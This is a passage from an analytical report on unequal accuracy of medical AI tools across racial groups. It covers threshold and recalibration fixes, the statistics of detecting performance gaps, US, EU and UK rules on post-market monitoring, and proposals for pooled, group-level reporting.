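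I think much of this dispute depends on whether the scores are wrong. If Group B's scores understate its risk, a lower threshold for Group B corrects a measurement error, and patients at the two cutoffs have the same actual risk. If the scores are well calibrated and the disease is less common in Group B, equalising detection might mean treating Group B patients once their risk reaches 6%, but Group A patients only once theirs reaches 10%. It is much harder to defend treating a Group B patient with an 8% risk but not an otherwise identical Group A patient.

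Even where the scores are wrong, race may be the wrong basis for adjusting the threshold. Suppose scores are too low only at a hospital whose slides are stained pale, and that hospital treats 70% of Group B and 20% of Group A. Lowering the threshold for Group B would cause extra false alarms among the 30% of its patients who go elsewhere, and would not help the Group A patients at the pale-stain hospital. Lowering the threshold at that hospital instead would correct the error for all its patients without using their race.

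A hospital also needs enough cases to set any new threshold. If it has 20 cancers on record in a group and chooses a threshold that catches 18 of them, the true sensitivity in that group could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

### Recalibrating or retraining locally

Recalibration changes a model's risk estimates to match what happens to local patients. A common method fits two numbers, *a* and *b*:

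new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds

Recalibration's intercept moves all the risks up or down, and its slope, *b*, spreads them out or draws them together. If the odds of disease at a hospital are twice what the model predicts, recalibration turns a 10% risk into 18% and a 30% risk into 46%. Patients stay in the same order as long as *b* is positive, so recalibration can't fix a model that ranks one group's patients poorly.

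Recalibration can also leave a gap almost unchanged if the hospital treats all its patients as one population. Suppose the model predicts a 10% risk for everyone. That is correct for the 900 patients in Group A, but the true risk for the 100 patients in Group B is 20%. The overall rate is 11%, so recalibration raises everyone's predicted risk to 11%. The hospital's average is now correct, but the model still understates Group B's risk by nearly half.

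Recalibrating separately for each group would correct this, but it again requires recorded race and enough outcomes. For prognostic tools, those outcomes take years to observe. A hospital checking a ten-year risk of metastasis would need patients whose cancers it diagnosed at least ten years ago.

Retraining a model can change how it ranks patients as well as the risks it assigns them. Trafton reports that Haoran Zhang, one of the MIT study's lead authors, advises hospitals to test bought models on their own patients and, where they have enough data, to train their own. Few hospitals could collect enough data from small patient groups to train a model for them. A hospital that diagnoses 200 prostate cancers a year, 8% of them in Black men, would need almost nine years to collect 140 cancers from Black patients, about the number needed just to detect a 10-point drop in sensitivity.

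Hospitals could reduce the gaps sooner by working together. Federated learning lets them train a shared model without pooling patient records, but they would have to keep the model from learning which hospital each slide came from.

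## Who must check for unequal performance once a system is in use?

No device rule now in force in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom clearly requires anyone to compare a tool's accuracy between racial groups once it is in routine use. Makers in all three must watch for safety problems after they sell a medical device, but that duty doesn't clearly include this comparison. From August 2028, the EU will come closest to requiring it.

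### American makers and the FDA

US law relies mainly on incident reports. A maker must tell the FDA when it learns that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker.

Incident reports are a poor way to find a performance gap between patient groups. If software misses 5% of cancers in one group and 10% in another, each individual miss looks the same in both groups, and the pathologist who signed the report may seem to be the cause. The gap appears only when someone counts the cancers found and missed in each group, and nobody has a general duty to do that.

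In January 2025 the FDA proposed something broader, draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their working life (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the guidance encourages makers to test their products in representative populations, address bias early and monitor for drift, a change in performance after release. The law firm describes these steps as "increasingly expected", but they are not compulsory, because FDA guidance does not bind makers even when it is final. This guidance was still a draft in May 2026 (Chen, 2026, *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*), and the FDA has put the final version on the lower-priority "B-list" of its agenda.

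The FDA finished its guidance on change control plans in August 2025 (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Those plans cover changes that a maker chooses to make, but a hospital's patients or stains can change without the maker knowing.

### American hospitals and the civil-rights rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly every hospital. A 2024 regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". These range from AI software to paper flowcharts for triage, as Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* points out, provided they support clinical decisions. The regulation puts three duties on the hospital and none on the maker (eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in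 Health Programs or Activities* (2024) has the full text):

- It must not discriminate through its use of such a tool.
- It must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The second and third duties have applied since May 2025, but they depend on a tool's inputs rather than on how well it works for different patients. Paige Prostate, Galen and GI Genius analyse only images, so a hospital apparently doesn't have to list them, even though the Mount Sinai study found signs of patients' race in slides. It would have to list ArteraAI Breast, which uses the patient's age. A hospital would also have to list an image-only tool if it corrected a performance gap by lowering the threshold for Black patients, because race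 would then be an input, but not if it left the gap uncorrected.

The first duty covers every tool, but it may not forbid unintended gaps in performance. American lawyers distinguish intentional discrimination from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice harms one group more than another. On 23 July 2026, the federal health department announced that it was ending liability for disparate impact under its Title VI regulations (HHS, 2026). Title VI is the 1964 law against discrimination by race, colour and national origin, and Section 1557 incorporates its prohibition. *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (LeadingAge, 2026) reports that the change took effect immediately and without public comment.

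Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* lists Section 1557 among the laws that adopted the disparate impact test, so a court might still apply that test. But HHS, which enforces the tool rule, now seems unlikely to pursue a hospital over an unintended racial gap. Even before the rule's 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology called HHS's enforcement plans unclear.

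The rule is still in force. In October 2025, a court struck down parts of the wider 2024 regulation, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain in effect.

### Tests developed by one laboratory

A laboratory can also build a test for its own use instead of buying one. A large academic centre could train a biomarker predictor with a public foundation model and a few hundred labelled slides. Artera's prostate cancer test, which the company runs itself, is a commercial example of a laboratory-developed test.

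The FDA issued a regulation in 2024 to bring these tests under its device rules. A federal court in Texas struck it down on 31 March 2025, and the agency withdrew it in September. Laboratories must still follow the federal standards known as CLIA. Before reporting patients' results, a laboratory must establish the accuracy and precision of any test it has developed or modified. For an unmodified test that the FDA has authorised, it must verify that it can match the maker's stated performance. CLIA does not require performance results by race in either case.

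A laboratory can therefore use an in-house pathology model in patient care with less outside review than Paige Prostate had, and without a public summary of the evidence for the model. Software that a company sells to laboratories is still a medical device.

### Europe's device laws and the AI Act

In the EU, slide-reading software comes under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), because it examines specimens taken from the body, and CADe comes under the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR). The IVDR puts software for diagnosing cancer in class C, its second-highest risk class. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess a new class C product before sale. Once the product is on sale, the maker must collect performance data, update a safety report at least once a year and report serious incidents.

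A maker must also tell the authorities if wrong results become significantly more common than its stated performance implies. This is closer to monitoring than the American system of incident reports is. But if the maker has stated only an overall sensitivity, there is no baseline for judging a decline among Black patients or women.

Hospitals may make and use their own diagnostic software without involving a notified body if they meet certain conditions. They must publish a declaration about the software and review their experience of using it.

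The AI Act will add more specific duties. Makers of high-risk systems will have to use sufficiently representative data, examine it for bias and monitor their products after sale. Their instructions will have to state accuracy for specific groups of people "when appropriate". Hospitals will have to follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign trained staff to oversee it, but they will not have to calculate its accuracy by group. They will also have to ensure that any input data they control is suitable for the system's purpose. This duty could extend to how a laboratory stains its slides.

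These duties were due to apply to medical devices on 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, amended the Act and moved the date to 2 August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Cooley adds that a model already on sale by the deadline can stay on sale without meeting the new duties unless its design changes significantly. Hospitals could therefore be buying older products without group-level results well after 2028, and makers may have a reason to delay major improvements.

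The amendment also narrows the definition of a "safety component", so that AI that only assists users is not automatically high-risk if its failure would not endanger anyone. This should make little difference here, because most slide-reading and polyp-detection software is the medical device itself, not a component of one, and missing a cancer endangers the patient.

Medical devices nearly became exempt from the direct duties. The European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements for them into the device laws. *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), by Health Action International, a group campaigning against the plan, warned that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the meaningful obligations. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, by the trade association MedTech Europe, supported Parliament, arguing that makers needed legal certainty and an efficient system. The member states'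 position prevailed, so both sets of requirements will apply. *Artificial intelligence*, by Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, says that a single integrated assessment will cover both.

That could still change. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* reports that the Commission can now limit AI Act requirements where a device law already contains similar ones. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make the device laws the main framework for medical AI (Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026)). Parliament's public health committee has backed it with some changes (RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*), but it is not yet law. If it passes, the August 2028 duties will matter less than whatever the revised device laws require about bias.

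### The United Kingdom

Since June 2025, manufacturers selling medical devices in Great Britain have had to follow a surveillance plan for each product and report serious incidents within 15 days. These rules apply to medical devices in general and do not require manufacturers to break down results by ethnicity.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up a commission in 2025 to advise on rules for healthcare AI. Of the 761 people and organisations that answered its call for evidence, 73% thought the current framework was not sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The respondents chose to take part, so the figure is weak evidence of British opinion in general.

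The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) lists the main ones: staged authorisation, with new models used under close supervision at first; continuous monitoring; a way for the public to look up safety information; and stronger enforcement powers. NICE's four-year permission for CADe, which obliges companies to collect evidence, already resembles the first stage. One principle from workshops with 78 members of the public was that AI should not give any group worse care. The recommendations are not yet binding because the government has yet to respond.

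In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 already requires public bodies, including public hospitals, to give due regard to eliminating discrimination and advancing equality. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that a police force had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The force could not rely on the maker's assurances, and the maker had kept details of its training data confidential. The same reasoning should apply to a public hospital that buys slide-reading software, though the court didn't specify how large a test would be enough.

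### What professional bodies advise

Voluntary recommendations go further than the law. STANDING Together, an international project led from Birmingham in England, published 29 recommendations in December 2024. Eighteen concern how to document a health dataset: who is in it, who is missing, how staff recorded characteristics such as ethnicity, and what biases are known. Under the other 11, people who use the data should identify in advance which groups a tool might harm, test it in those groups and report the results with their uncertainty.

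Following these recommendations would have filled several of the gaps described earlier. The documentation for the HISTAI slide collection would include where the slides came from, and HyperKvasir's would include a description of its patients or the reason one could not be given. Buyers need this information to tell which groups to check first, although documentation doesn't make a model more accurate.

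The best-known advice for pathology laboratories is the College of American Pathologists' guideline on slide scanners. It recommends that a pathologist read at least 60 cases both on glass and on screen, at least two weeks apart, and that the laboratory investigate if the two diagnoses agree in fewer than 95% of cases. This tests whether the scanner is good enough for a human reader, not how well an AI system performs. If 8% of the patients are Black, 60 cases will include only about five Black patients. A 2024 concept paper from the College discusses how laboratories should evaluate machine learning, but it is not a binding standard.

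Doctors are responsible for their own diagnoses, and patients can sue if a doctor negligently follows a wrong AI result. But a doctor can't detect a performance gap from personal experience. If a pathologist sees eight cancers a year in patients from a small group, the software would miss an average of 0.4 of them at 95% sensitivity and 0.8 at 90%. At either level, the pathologist would see at most one miss in most years.

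### Forty cancers a year

A whole hospital has more cases, but often still too few to show whether the software performs worse in one group. Suppose the hospital sees 40 cancers a year in one group and the software finds 36 of them, a sensitivity of 90%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 96%, so the software could be missing nearly a quarter of this group's cancers, or it could be performing as well as it does in a group where its sensitivity is 95%.

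More data narrows the interval slowly. After five years at the same rate, the hospital would have 200 cancers and an interval of about 85% to 93%. Detecting a drop in sensitivity from 95% to 90% requires about 435 cancers per group, which would take the hospital nearly 11 years to collect. If it had so many other patients that it knew their sensitivity almost exactly, about 185 cancers would be enough, but collecting them would still take more than four and a half years. The maker may have updated the software several times by then.

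The hospital can avoid some of the wait by testing the software on archived slides from the past five years before putting it into use. But scanning the slides takes time, and the older stains may have faded, as they had in the Iraqi study. The test also wouldn't show whether a new stain introduced next year will affect the software's performance.

All these calculations require the hospital to know which cancers the software missed. A laboratory can learn this from final diagnoses, ideally using an opinion the pathologist recorded before seeing the software's output. An endoscopy unit has no such check, so it can monitor only substitutes such as adenoma detection rate by group.

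### Pooling hospitals

Combining results from several hospitals is the obvious answer to small numbers. Suppose the software should find 95% of cancers, and hospitals investigate any group in which the yearly number of misses reaches a set limit:

| Yearly check | Chance of a false alarm in one group | Chance of any false alarm across ten groups | Chance of detecting a true drop to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
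| One hospital, 40 cancers per group, limit of 4 misses | 14% | 77% | 58% |
| One hospital, 40 cancers per group, limit of 6 misses | 1% | 13% | 21% |
| Eleven hospitals, 440 cancers per group, limit of 34 misses | 1% | Under 10% | About 95% |

A single hospital has to choose between frequent false alarms and missing most real gaps of this size. Eleven hospitals together can largely avoid both. (The third column treats the ten groups as independent, which groups defined by race, sex and age would not be, because they overlap.)

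However, pooling can hide a failure at one hospital. Suppose the software finds 95% of the group's cancers at ten hospitals but only 70% at the eleventh, which stains its slides pale. On average, the software would miss 20 cancers across the ten hospitals and 12 at the eleventh. The total of 32 is below the pooled limit, but the eleventh hospital's 12 misses are three times its own limit of four. A monitoring programme therefore needs a pooled check for moderate gaps that affect a group everywhere and a local check for large failures. It should also compare groups within each hospital before combining the results. Otherwise, a difference between hospitals could look like a racial gap, as it did in the chest X-ray models that Lotfinia and colleagues tested.

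Someone also has to pool the data. A manufacturer may have no data on patients' outcomes unless its customers share them, and a single hospital has too few cases to compare groups of patients. The VA could compare CADe's benefit by race and sex because it runs well over 100 facilities and could analyse their colonoscopies together. Independent hospitals would need a shared registry that uses common definitions of a miss and records the software version and scanner used for each case.

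### Should reporting by group be compulsory?

A hospital choosing between two products can't run a study of 435 cancers per group on each, and it can't find accuracy by race in the FDA's published summaries for Paige Prostate and Galen. A maker that checks for a performance gap and finds one may lose sales to a competitor that never checked. Requiring every maker to publish results for the same groups would remove that disadvantage and give makers a reason to recruit more patients from small groups.

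Cost is a serious objection to making each hospital responsible. Laboratories in Bessen and colleagues' survey already spent about 22 person-months validating AI analysis. Adding a separate study for every group would burden small laboratories most and might lead some to give up the software, including those that serve the patients the rule was meant to protect. It would be cheaper to require makers to produce the main results and hospitals to supply only a standard set of counts.

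Privacy is harder to protect in small groups. A table showing two metastases among 36 African American men could help someone identify a patient if it also named the hospital and the year. Publishing only pooled counts, and keeping each hospital's figures confidential, would reduce that risk. In the EU, the new Article 4a of the AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only where "strictly necessary". The EU's data protection bodies had asked for that limit in January, according to the National Law Review (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes the amendments that introduced Article 4a. The change removes one legal obstacle for makers, but they still can't use data that hospitals never recorded.

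Missing race data can hide a gap in performance between groups. Suppose a group has 50 cancers, but the hospital recorded race for only 40 of the patients. The software finds 38 of those 40 cancers and seven of the other ten. The hospital would report a sensitivity of 95% for the group, when the true figure is 90%. This could happen if, for example, patients without a recorded race arrived as emergencies and the laboratory rushed their samples. At Mount Sinai, race was missing for 19% of patients. A reporting rule should therefore require separate results for patients with no recorded race, because a poor result for them would suggest that the other figures may be too high.

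False alarms are a good argument against automatic penalties, but a weaker one against reporting. If a regulator suspended a product whenever any group crossed a limit, the first check in the table would put a hospital at risk of losing its software in about three years out of four, even with no real gap. A rule could instead require annual reporting of the counts and confidence intervals, and require the maker to investigate when a pooled limit is crossed or the same group does badly two years running. Makers would then have to explain a persistent gap, and the reports would still show when a group with no unusual results was too small to judge.
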